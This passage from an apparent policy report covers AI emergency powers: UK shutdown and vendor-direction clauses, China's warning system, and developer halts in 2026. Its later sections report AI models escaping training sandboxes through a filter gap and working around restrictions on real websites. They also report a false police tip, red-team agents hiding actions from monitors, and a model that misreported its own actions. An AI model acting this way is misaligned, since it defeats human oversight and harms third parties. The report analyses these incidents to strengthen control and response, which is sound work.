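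A better objection than those ministers emphasised is that a hostile state could misuse a shutdown system for data centres if it got into the secure channel. In the same Commons debate, Graeme Downie warned of a similar danger, that foreign manufacturers could remotely disable the small communications modules inside vehicles, medical devices and parts of the energy grid. He cited John Deere, which remotely locked tractors that Russian forces had stolen in Ukraine. Exercises could expose some of the faults in a shutdown system, but the government would also have to limit who can send a command and require a second person to confirm it.

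Another objection is that British services depend heavily on a few providers. An amendment from Matt Western, who chairs Parliament's national security strategy committee, would have limited how many customers in one sector a single managed service provider could serve. He was thinking of breaches and breakdowns, but the limit would also reduce the harm from isolating a provider on purpose.

### Directions to customers

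The government resisted a shutdown power but proposed another way to cut off a dangerous supplier. In UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), Baroness Lloyd of Effra, who led the bill in the Lords, proposed new clauses on "vendor-related directions". These would let the Secretary of State order an organisation to stop using a supplier's goods or services, or to remove, disable or modify them.

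The minister would have to judge that using the supplier poses or could pose a risk to national security, and that the direction is necessary and proportionate. The minister could issue the direction before any incident had happened. The supplier could be based abroad and provide the service from there, which partly answers the government's objection about foreign models. For example, a minister could order a British power company to disconnect from a model in Virginia, even without the power to switch off the model itself.

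| | Trigger | Who receives the order |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency regulations, 2004 Act | An emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur | Anyone the regulations cover |
| Sobel's clause | An AI-related compromise poses a catastrophic risk | Data centre operators |
| The bill's general directions | A compromise of an organisation's systems, or the threat of one, creates a national security risk | Regulated organisations |
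| Vendor-related directions | Using a supplier creates or could create a national security risk | Organisations specified in regulations |

The power would work best for a known list of important customers. Ministers could direct only organisations that regulations had specified, individually or by description. Both Houses would normally have to approve those regulations first, with a faster procedure for urgent cases, so writing the list early would be a readiness measure. The public could still use the model, so the power is narrower than the general restriction on access that CLTR wanted.

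Before giving a direction, the minister would have to consult the customer and the supplier where practicable, unless doing so would harm national security. The direction must state when it takes effect and give the customer reasonable time to do what it requires. The clauses set no expiry date for a direction, and they let the minister forbid a recipient from revealing that it exists if national security requires it. Secrecy may be sensible when the supplier is hostile, but in an AI incident other customers might need the same warning. A separate amendment would also let the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior Cabinet Office minister, use the powers, which would help if the Secretary of State were out of reach.

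The government designed these clauses for risky suppliers in general. Lord Holmes, quoted by Mondaq, described them as a parallel regime for high-risk vendors and said that companies might have to submit technology contracts to the Cabinet Office for clearance before signing. Officials would learn who depends on which supplier, but this would be a heavy burden on companies just to create an inventory. A simple register of critical AI services would burden them less.

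### The October clause on AI agents

On 19 October the government tabled a further amendment, on incidents in which people lose oversight or control of AI agents. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the purpose is to learn how AI cyber security incidents occur and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow, and would presumably settle much of the detail about what companies must hand over.

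Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause as covering AI companies anywhere in the world and giving the government very broad discretion to inspect them and test their platforms. If so, the power would go well beyond requesting an incident report. Test results and access to a developer's systems would help officials check the developer's own account, which matters because OpenAI for weeks misunderstood what its agents were doing.

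The power to demand information from foreign companies is hard to reconcile with the government's case against a shutdown power. If Britain can demand information from a company in California, the location of a model there does not fully justify having no power over it. Ministers could reasonably answer that a company is more likely to hand over documents than to stop a profitable service. Either power would be hard to enforce against a company with no staff or assets in Britain, but the largest American developers have offices in London and British customers they could lose.

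The main criticism of the clause as a readiness tool is that it does not cover near misses. OpenAI's early alerts in June might not have counted, because a developer that believes it still has control can say that no incident has occurred. Extending the clause to attempts to leave a test environment, successful or not, would close much of this gap. To avoid thousands of trivial reports, ministers would need to set a threshold, such as requiring reports only of attempts that got past at least one security control.

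The accompanying changes would also restrict international information sharing under the bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). MPs had worried in June about passing information to countries without fair trials. The limit addresses that concern, but it excludes Japan and South Korea, and an AI incident could easily involve data centres in either country. An exception for technical warnings, with personal data removed, would be safer than leaving those countries uninformed.

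The October clause therefore goes some way towards meeting CLTR's request for information, though mostly after something has gone wrong. The government has left the details to regulations, so the power could turn out much narrower or broader than it looks.

### The bill's progress

The government introduced the bill in November 2025. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) records that the Commons passed it on 16 June 2026 and that detailed examination in the Lords began on 1 September. The Commons must also agree to anything the Lords add, including the October clause. Some of the new powers could not be used immediately after royal assent, because ministers would still have to consult industry and write the secondary legislation.

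The department that first proposed the bill no longer exists, and the government made 64 amendments under its successor, according to Mondaq. Lord Birt thought the bill was still too narrow because it covers 12 infrastructure sectors and leaves out much of the economy. He proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience that could recommend new sectors as threats emerged, but the government rejected the idea. The bill does make Ofcom the single regulator for data centres. Officials would then know to contact Ofcom first in an AI incident, which would work provided Ofcom kept staff on duty who could respond.

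### An Australian counterpart

In September 2026 Andrew Gee, an independent member of Australia's House of Representatives, proposed an AI Kill Switch and Data Centre Control Bill. As its title indicates, it covers both AI systems and data centres, as Sobel's clause does, whereas the American bill covers only developers. Covering both suits a country that hosts a lot of computing but few frontier developers, although Australian ministers could raise the same objection about models that run abroad. Gee would need votes from the governing Labor Party, which has a majority in the House. Faster reporting may be the more urgent reform in Australia, because OpenAI took a long time to notify the authorities there of a breach.

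### The War Book

Britain has prepared in stages before. From 1911 officials compiled War Books, which listed what each government department had to do as the country moved from peace to war. They drafted orders and telegrams in advance so that many departments could act together once the cabinet decided. In 1914 the government began the precautionary stage on 29 July, six days before it declared war.

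The book did not supply legal authority. Mason argues in *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* that officials could not have designed or carried out the 1939 edition without existing emergency powers and the unbroken series of earlier books. Parliament passed the Emergency Powers (Defence) Act on 24 August 1939, ten days before the declaration of war. An AI version would likewise need both written instructions for departments and data centres and draft directions that lawyers had already checked against the 2004 Act and the new bill.

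The comparison has limits. War in 1939 followed months of visible tension, while an AI incident might give officials only a few hours to respond. The War Book's instructions also went to government departments, which ministers controlled, whereas private companies, some of them foreign, would do much of the work in an AI incident. Those companies would have to agree to their part beforehand or be legally required to do it.

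Secrecy was a problem even inside the government. Mason uses the memoirs of Ronald Wells, a civil servant who in 1935 joined the committee responsible for the book, to question the assumption that public servants could activate it without ever having seen it. A modern plan might be kept secret for good reason, since it would show an attacker which sites matter most. But data centre engineers, including those on the night shift, would need to have read and practised at least the instructions they would have to carry out.

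## China's emergency response system and its extension to AI

China already has a standing system for emergencies of nearly every kind, and its officials have begun to add AI to it, while Britain and the United States are still debating special powers for AI incidents. The system's legal basis is the *Emergency Response Law* (2024), a revision of a 2007 law. The law covers four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response, and recovery (China Daily, 2024).

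In the first phase, local governments register and inspect hazardous sites, and every organisation must look for dangers on its own premises. In the second, agencies monitor those dangers and issue warnings. The third phase begins when an emergency occurs. In the fourth, officials restore services, investigate the cause and report to a higher level of government.

### Coloured warnings

Warnings are graded blue, yellow, orange or red, with red the highest. The grade depends on how urgent the danger is, how it is developing and how much harm it could do. The State Council (China's cabinet) or a ministry it chooses writes the exact standards. When an emergency is imminent or has become more likely, a local government at county level or above issues the warning and declares a "warning period" in the area.

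A warning period is a readiness stage, because it obliges officials to act.

| Warning | What the local government must do |
|---|---|
| Blue or yellow | Activate the emergency plan, order agencies to collect and report information, have experts keep reassessing the danger, and publish forecasts and advice |
| Orange or red | All of the above, plus one or more further measures, such as putting rescue teams on standby, guarding important sites, keeping power and communications running, moving people, or closing places exposed to the danger |

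A separate scale of four response levels covers the emergency itself, and the two scales often operate together. In June 2024, according to Xinhua's *China raises emergency response to rainstorms* (2024), the weather service raised its rainstorm response from level III to level II on the day forecasters renewed an orange alert.

The duties in the table fall on governments. Telecoms operators and internet companies must carry warnings quickly and free of charge, and any organisation must supply information that officials need and obey their lawful orders. But the law does not specify duties for data centres at each warning colour. It leaves such details to specialised plans, which grade cyber or data incidents in general. Xinhua's *China introduces emergency cybersecurity plan* (2017) describes a national plan with four warning levels. The cybersecurity plan of Guangyuan (2022), a city in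 Sichuan, has one procedure for red warnings, another for orange and a third for both yellow and blue.

China's rule for ending a warning is clearer than anything in the American AI Kill Switch Act. Once the facts show that the emergency cannot happen or that the danger has passed, the government that issued the warning must immediately lift it and end the measures it took. But a warning needs a start time and doesn't need an end date, and the same government judges whether the danger has passed.

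### What officials could do to a data centre

The *National Overall Emergency Plan*, which the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued in February 2025, classes cybersecurity incidents as accidents. If an AI system caused one, officials could use the powers over accidents in China's emergency response law to control the source of the danger, ban the use of equipment, close premises and suspend business activity that might make the harm worse. None of this requires a state of emergency, which the law reserves for threats that ordinary emergency measures cannot control.

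Officials' powers are less certain before an incident. Under an orange or red warning, the law lets them close places that are exposed to harm, but a data centre running a dangerous model would be the source of the harm. The national plan goes further and mentions suspending businesses and operations during a warning period where necessary and lawful, but officials would still need a law permitting the particular order.

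Officials could also have trouble classifying an AI incident. Coloured warnings apply to natural disasters, accidents and public health emergencies, while crime and terrorism fall under a fourth category with separate grading rules. In the first hours of an attack, officials may not know whether an AI agent is acting on its own or for a criminal. Players in RAND's exercises faced the same uncertainty, and in China it could affect which powers apply. For crime and terrorism, the law adds a power to control the electricity supply to buildings and equipment in a particular area.

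### Where AI enters the system

The national plan mentions AI safety once, in a long list of things that officials should monitor, alongside earthquakes, plant pests and unusual movements in financial markets. It gives AI no incident category, warning standard or lead agency of its own, although the Cyberspace Administration would coordinate the response if the incident counted as a cyber one. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, take the mention as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks, but one entry in a list is too little evidence for that.

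TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, adds detail in an emergency guide for generative AI services. It consulted on a draft for two weeks in December 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency*. The final version, dated 15 September 2025, follows the same four phases as the law and advises companies to monitor their models' inputs and outputs automatically.

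The guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that severity depends partly on business losses and the importance of the affected services and data. Zhang and colleagues trace the ten categories to a general cybersecurity standard, so even the system's most AI-specific grades are partly borrowed.

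| Grades | Source | Specific to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Four warning colours | Emergency Response Law | No |
| Four cybersecurity warning levels | National plan of 2017 | No |
| Four severity levels for generative AI incidents | TC260's guide | Yes, with categories from a cybersecurity standard |
| "Yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous capabilities | Voluntary framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, 2025 | Yes |

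Loss of control was not the guide's main concern. Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) treats it as a content control standard that also covers cyberattacks. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* finds that China's generative AI standards as a group reflect leaders' worries about output the Party finds objectionable. A company could follow the guide closely and become very quick at removing forbidden images without ever practising how to cut off an agent that had reached another company's servers.

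General cyber grades have a different weakness, which is that they measure damage already done. Under a *Cybersecurity Incident Grading Guide*, apparently an annex to draft reporting rules from 2023, an incident normally belongs in the top grade if it meets any one of several conditions. Examples include:

- a critical information system stops completely for more than six hours;
- more than 10 million people lose water, power, heating or transport;
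- personal information about more than 100 million people leaks;
- direct economic losses exceed 100 million yuan (about $14 million).

A duty officer can apply numerical thresholds like these more easily than the word "widespread" in the Institute for Security and Technology's scale. But the reported effects of the Hugging Face breach would not clearly meet any of them.

### Adding developers' safety policies

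Zhang and colleagues propose a way to fill the gap before harm occurs. They first published the argument in November 2025 as *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, and revised it under the new title for a conference in June 2026. Their main tool is the frontier safety policy, in which a developer promises specific safeguards if its models reach certain dangerous capabilities. They argue that these policies would supply technical detail for the first two phases of China's system, and suggest other measures for the last two.

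| Phase | Main measures proposed for AI |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Safeguards tied to capability thresholds, shared information about threats, and direct channels between developers and officials |
| Monitoring and early warning | Regular tests for dangerous capabilities, monitoring of suspicious requests, and checks by compute providers for AI systems copying themselves |
| Response and rescue | Restricting access to dangerous models, fixing faults and reporting incidents |
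| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigations that do not seek to blame individuals, revised policies, and exercises based on past incidents |

China could use an existing procedure to implement the first two rows. Companies that offer influential generative AI services to the public must register their models and pass a security assessment. Zhang and colleagues propose that approval also require a frontier safety policy and tests for catastrophic risks. The policy would have to specify several thresholds beyond the current model's abilities and the safeguards required at each.

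The proposal is practical because regulators would not have to create a new licensing system. The existing standard for these services covers 31 risks, including discrimination and illegal content. In an early draft from February 2024, TC260 also told developers to pay attention to models that might copy themselves, write malware or help make biological weapons, so the idea of testing for such dangers is not new to it.

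However, registration applies to services for the public, so it could miss an internal prototype, as could the AI Kill Switch Act and Sobel's clause. Regulators could close this gap by requiring a safety policy before a large training run instead of before release.

### Capabilities and events

The mapping is convincing for prevention but weaker for warning. Zhang and colleagues compare capability tests to the sensors that give early warning of earthquakes, but those sensors detect an earthquake that has already begun. A capability test shows what a model could do under certain conditions, and a model that can copy itself to another server may never do so outside a test.

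Under Chinese law, officials register dangerous sites such as chemical plants, inspect them and order precautions, but they don't issue an orange alert just because a site exists. Officials could similarly register an AI model that crosses a capability threshold. Its developer and the data centres running it would then have standing duties, such as keeping an engineer on call and testing the shutdown procedure.

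The rule for lifting warnings supports this division. Suppose a regulator issued a yellow warning because a new model could copy itself in 30% of tests. The result would probably be the same a month later, so the danger would not have passed. The warning could then stay in force for as long as anyone used the model, and people would soon ignore it.

Events could then set the warning colour. For example, a blue warning might follow if an agent based on a registered model gets past a security control, and an orange one if copies appear outside the developer's network. Capability would still matter, because the same escape is more dangerous if the model is good at hacking, but a test score alone would not count as an emergency.

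Location is another difficulty. A Chinese warning names the area that an emergency may affect, which is easier for a flood than for an AI model. A model hosted in one province can serve users in all of them, and people abroad can run a copy if the developer has published its weights. The law assigns emergencies that cross regional boundaries to a higher level of government, so warnings about frontier models would probably have to come from the central government. The proposal's main response is to restrict access to the model, which comes too late once the weights are published. Officials would then have to rely on compute providers to find and stop the copies, and they could not compel providers abroad to do so.

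The proposal also depends on companies writing honest policies and following them. Three Chinese developers promised at the 2024 Seoul AI summit to publish safety frameworks, but Zhang and colleagues report that none had done so. Western promises are not secure either. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development. Zhang and colleagues see this as a reason to make the policies compulsory. That would help where policies are missing, but if each company still chose its own thresholds, the same model could trigger safeguards at one developer and not at another.

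### Speed and outside checks

An established chain of command should make decisions faster. In the earlier timing example, the unprepared team spent 20 of its 40 hours on the decision. Chinese officials already know who leads at each level, and when necessary a county may bypass the government directly above it and report to a higher one. Two other rules in the national plan would suit AI well. Officials must immediately report an event that could become a major emergency, even if it does not yet meet the grading thresholds, and they should raise the response level decisively for unlikely but extreme events.

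Covid-19 showed that the system can respond more slowly than its clear chain of command suggests. Cao Yanlin, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, writes that local governments were unsure at first whether to apply the emergency law or the law on infectious diseases. In its 2021 explanation of the planned revision, the State Council admitted that weak reporting rules had affected how promptly and accurately information moved.

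The revised law bans officials from delaying, falsifying or concealing reports, and from obstructing reports by others. It also punishes officials whose failure to take precautions leads to an emergency. Officials who report an incident may therefore be providing evidence of their own failure, which gives them a reason to wait. Developers in other countries have a similar motive, but journalists and rival companies are more likely to expose them.

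The law requires governments to support news reporting but also to "guide" it, and during a warning period they manage coverage of official forecasts. It penalises people who invent false information about an emergency or knowingly spread it. Governments must also correct "incomplete" information that might affect social stability, and almost any early report about a misbehaving model would be incomplete. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. A Chinese company in the same position would have to tell the authorities, and might hesitate to tell anyone else until it had agreed on an account with them.

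Companies would also have limited means to challenge a mistaken closure, which could take effect quickly and last a long time. Under the law, measures must be proportionate, officials should choose the option that least harms people's rights, and governments must pay fair compensation for property they requisition. But the law creates no fast court hearing for a company that disputes an order, and it suspends legal deadlines when emergency measures prevent a case from going ahead. The State Council acknowledged in its explanation that unclear protections had made it easy for responders to infringe the rights of organisations and individuals.

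### China's response to OpenClaw

Early in 2026 Chinese technology companies and local governments rapidly adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In February the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that attackers or faulty settings could cause OpenClaw to take unauthorised actions. In March the national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misread an instruction and delete emails or production data. Regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, and an industry alliance told organisations to monitor the agents and shut down any that behaved abnormally.

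Officials acted before a disaster and restricted only organisations they could easily direct, which is close to how a low readiness stage should work. But Zhang and colleagues mention no warning colour, response level or rule for lifting the restrictions. The authorities seem to have relied on ordinary administrative pressure, which is quick but leaves users unsure when the restrictions will end.

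In May the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies issued opinions on the responsible use of AI agents. The chair's statement at a July conference in Shanghai called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for international mechanisms to manage crises. Neither document gave AI its own colour-coded warning levels.

### Which countries' emergency plans cover AI

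The broadest comparison so far is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the project. The writing group came from Chinese institutions and the conference itself, and contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and several foreign organisations. They used public documents to assess 24 countries:

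- **High income:** Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Israel, Italy, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.
- **Upper-middle income:** Brazil, China, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa, Thailand, Turkey and Vietnam.
- **Lower-middle and low income:** Egypt, Ethiopia and India.

One question was whether an emergency plan or response procedure covers AI. General cybersecurity rules counted only if they mentioned AI. The assessors combined the answer with five others to place each country in a tier for incident response.

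| Tier | What a country needs |
|---|---|
| S | A plan covering AI, a review after an incident, an exercise or real response, and either coordination between agencies or a record of recovery |
| A | A plan covering AI, an exercise or real response, and one of coordination, review or recovery |
| B | A plan covering AI and one of coordination, an exercise or a real response |
| C | Only a plan, an exercise or a real response |
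| D | None of these |

Around 40% of the countries, or about ten, reached tier S or A. To reach tier S, A or B, a country needs a plan that covers AI. The assessment publishes results for the combined indicator but doesn't list which countries passed the question about plans. China has a good case for passing that question because TC260's guide is a response procedure written for AI.

Even tier A is a modest standard, which a country could reach with a written plan, a rule on coordination and one exercise since 2024. None of the six questions covers whether officials can reach a data centre at night or whether an operator can disconnect a customer. Only five of the 24 countries reached the top two tiers on a related indicator, which covers control over deployment, including arrangements to suspend or withdraw an AI system. Sixteen did so for monitoring risks, so governments are much better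 prepared to notice a dangerous system than to stop one.

The evidence ends on 31 August 2026, so it does not cover the American guidance on incidents and the British announcements of October. The assessors warn that a "no" means only that they found no public evidence. Some governments may keep their plans secret, and a published plan may never have been tested.

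## Pauses and halts by AI developers in 2026

AI developers can stop their own models without a statute, a court order or a declared emergency. OpenAI did so several times in 2026, and Anthropic disconnected its internal tests from the live internet. No government has yet run a readiness stage for AI, so these company decisions are the closest thing to a trial of one.

### Frontier safety policies

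According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), twelve companies have published frontier safety policies since the 2024 Seoul summit, the policies tie stricter safeguards to dangerous capabilities named in advance, and new laws increasingly rely on them to hold companies to account. One feature the policies share, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, is a commitment to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the safeguards are ready.

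In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply its *Preparedness Framework*, which it had last revised in April 2025. The framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains the two thresholds for each.

| Threshold | What the model could do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Amplify existing routes to severe harm | Put sufficient safeguards in place before release |
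| Critical | Open up unprecedented new routes to severe harm | Put sufficient safeguards in place during development too, whether or not it plans a release |

Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. The framework has a trigger, a deciding authority and required measures, but no expiry date. A restriction ends when the leaders are satisfied with the safeguards.

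The thresholds leave out some of the behaviour that matters most for loss of control. OpenAI put autonomous replication and undermining safeguards into separate "research categories", for which it was still working out threat models and tests. A model that evaded its monitors would not reach a threshold for that alone, although it might for its hacking skill.

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided the overall level of risk does not rise. That condition is sensible, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met it, at a time when competitive pressure to relax its requirements was strongest.

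### The pause in August

In its first halt, immediately after the July breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from producing output for any job that could run code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), engineers soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which jobs could resume.

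On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI says a model at this level can devise and carry out new attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's framework then required it to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI acted because it could not rule out a danger, a much lower threshold than that of the AI Kill Switch Act, which requires an incident to have already occurred.

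Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success, for the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, but smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Fortune (2026) reports that work on customer products also continued. In containment terms, this was closer to throttling than to a shutdown.

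Some restart conditions were easier to verify than others. Astra jobs could resume once staff had moved them to environments that met a stricter security standard, which an auditor could check. Safety research was first in the queue. For the largest run, OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the model behaves as intended and accepts human oversight, but the August announcement set no measurable test for how much evidence was enough.

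OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring required extra computing power equal to about 20% of the amount being monitored, and said the measures were very costly and delayed its research. The blogger thezvi took the expense as a sign that the company meant what it said, but complained that OpenAI still treated a deeper problem as an ordinary engineering problem.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after staff saw new kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had missed.

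### The escape of 20 September

The September pause began with a much smaller incident than the July breach. A research model in training had to identify a person from biographical clues, using a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, the search tool returned irrelevant results, so the model wrote code to query other search engines, but the attempt failed. It also guessed that the question came from a public benchmark and looked for the answer there. Eventually it found a gap in the website address filter and used it to query a public chatbot.

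A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI's safety case relied on the model being unable to reach the live internet, and on monitoring to detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, but the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes.

OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. It said it would resume after confirming that the gap was closed and testing its defences with further attacks. It also abandoned the model involved, although training had correctly penalised the behaviour. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI would train a replacement in a new run, with additional work on alignment.

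A failed assumption makes a good trigger because staff can check it before any harm occurs. But a company may write down the wrong assumptions. The two that OpenAI disclosed did not cover whether a run would stop after an alert, and this run did not stop.

### How OpenAI restarted

Before resuming training, OpenAI assigned teams of agents, running on its best hacking models, to break out of its research systems. The agents found unknown software flaws, ways to escape virtual machines and a way to signal to each other through the hardware. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI says the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. But in a longer statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it acknowledges that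 some of the weaknesses did let agents reach the live internet. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October.

Outsiders could not check the restart conditions beforehand because OpenAI published its account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several vulnerabilities from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

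Some restrictions outlasted the 11-day pause. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reports that this will continue until better safeguards justify wider access, and the company gave no criteria for deciding when they do.

OpenAI has also divided a model's life into three stages: research, use by employees and release to the public. Under its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. In the research stage, OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring because it cannot yet be confident of the model's behaviour. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI cancelled the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra around the end of September. The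 model had been less honest than its predecessor about its own actions and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised, the report said.

### A central halt system

In the September incident, a member of staff acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the automatic stop did not work. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that this caused "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". The run continued for another two and a half hours before someone ended it by hand.

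If the September alert fell under the 30-minute rule that OpenAI had announced a month earlier for its most severe alerts, the run continued for about two hours past the deadline. The broken switch may have done more harm than having no automatic switch, because staff could take its inaction as a sign that the run had passed the system's checks.

In November the company introduced a replacement, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

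1. A researcher who starts a job obtains an identification number for it. A job that uses AI agents must also have an approved safety case.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the number is still valid.
3. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system tells Control Room to cancel the number, and the software refuses all further requests.

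OpenAI put the check in the programs that run the models, so a halt does not depend on the job's own code. Thousands of researchers write and change that code, whereas the programs that run the models are fewer and more uniform. Output can continue for up to 35 seconds after a halt order, because these programs briefly store recent permissions instead of requesting a new one each time. If Control Room fails, the programs refuse every request. Gruetzemacher recommends this fail-safe design for circuit breakers, although here a fault stops all research with the models.

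CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that after Control Room cuts off a job's access to the model, the rest of the job may keep running. A program that an agent had already planted on someone else's server would presumably keep running too. Control Room also could not stop a stolen or escaped copy of a model on other hardware, because that copy would not need permission to run. OpenAI has not published independent test results or said how often it has used the system.

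### Detection takes longer than halting

The next table compares the September incident with the limits OpenAI has since set for itself. The limit for alerts is a target, measured from when the monitoring system first detects the activity.

| Step | 20 September | Current limit |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an alert | Up to 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Decide | 3 minutes to acknowledge, then confusion | 30 minutes |
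| Stop the model | About 2 hours 30 minutes | 35 seconds |
| Total | Up to 2 hours 48 minutes | About 1 hour |

At these limits, halting takes about 1% of the total time. OpenAI is trying to reduce the 35 seconds to zero, but it would save far more time by deciding faster. One way would be to pause first and investigate afterwards, which would cause little disruption if staff can restart a job easily.

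The delay can be much longer when no alert goes off, as it was at Anthropic. On 9 October the company disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude models had taken actions nobody had asked for on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

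One of these actions was the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent in July to a website about unsolved murders, where it was marked as spam. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune. Because the tip went undetected for 72 days, the speed of Anthropic's shutdown equipment made almost no difference. Even if a halt had taken two and a half hours, an instant switch would have shortened the episode by about 0.1%.

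Cutting models off from the internet is a reasonable answer to slow detection, because a model that cannot reach a police website cannot send it anything, even if no one is watching. Anthropic began limiting its newest models' internet access about two weeks before OpenAI announced its own offline training. However, the restriction makes tests less realistic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, said that physically disconnecting AI data centres would mean stationing research teams at them, and he doubted that the benefit would justify the burden. OpenAI chose a less burdensome arrangement, in which its models can practise on a large store of saved web pages.

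Faster detection may also become harder. OpenAI's monitors examine a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. With less reasoning to examine, monitors could take longer to detect a problem, which would delay the order to halt.

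### The policy frameworks of June 2026

Both companies published proposals for US legislation in June, before the worst of these incidents. The proposals differ most on whether officials should be able to stop anything.

The framework from Anthropic (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. It offers legislators several options for blocking unsafe models. A government agency might fine a developer, bar it from releasing more models until it corrects a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict access to models already in use.

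Anthropic's proposal also contains one emergency power. It suggests that the agency might normally have to sue to obtain these remedies, but could impose them provisionally in cases of imminent catastrophic risk. The provisional remedies would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them. Orders under the AI Kill Switch Act have no such expiry, so Anthropic's proposal better protects against a temporary measure becoming permanent.

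The power would still have many gaps. All the listed remedies concern the release or use of models, so none would stop a training run like the one in September. Under another option, the agency could act only on specified violations, not on its own assessment of risk. An official with alarming intelligence about a model would have to wait until the developer or an independent evaluator reached the same conclusion. Developers would have 15 days to report a critical incident. A loss of control would count as one only if it killed or injured someone, unless it fell under another heading such as stolen weights. The false tip in Philadelphia would probably not have qualified as a critical incident.

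OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is weaker as a readiness measure. It would require developers to submit the most capable models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, for testing before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The incident reports it describes concern released models, so they would not have covered the September escape.

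OpenAI's blueprint is mainly a plan for gathering information. In it, OpenAI argues that elected governments should decide how fast AI develops, and that they first need an institution that can measure progress, particularly towards AI systems that improve themselves. Building that institution first makes sense for long-term policy, but in an emergency CAISI could discover that a model was dangerous and have no power to delay it.

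### The proposals of November 2026

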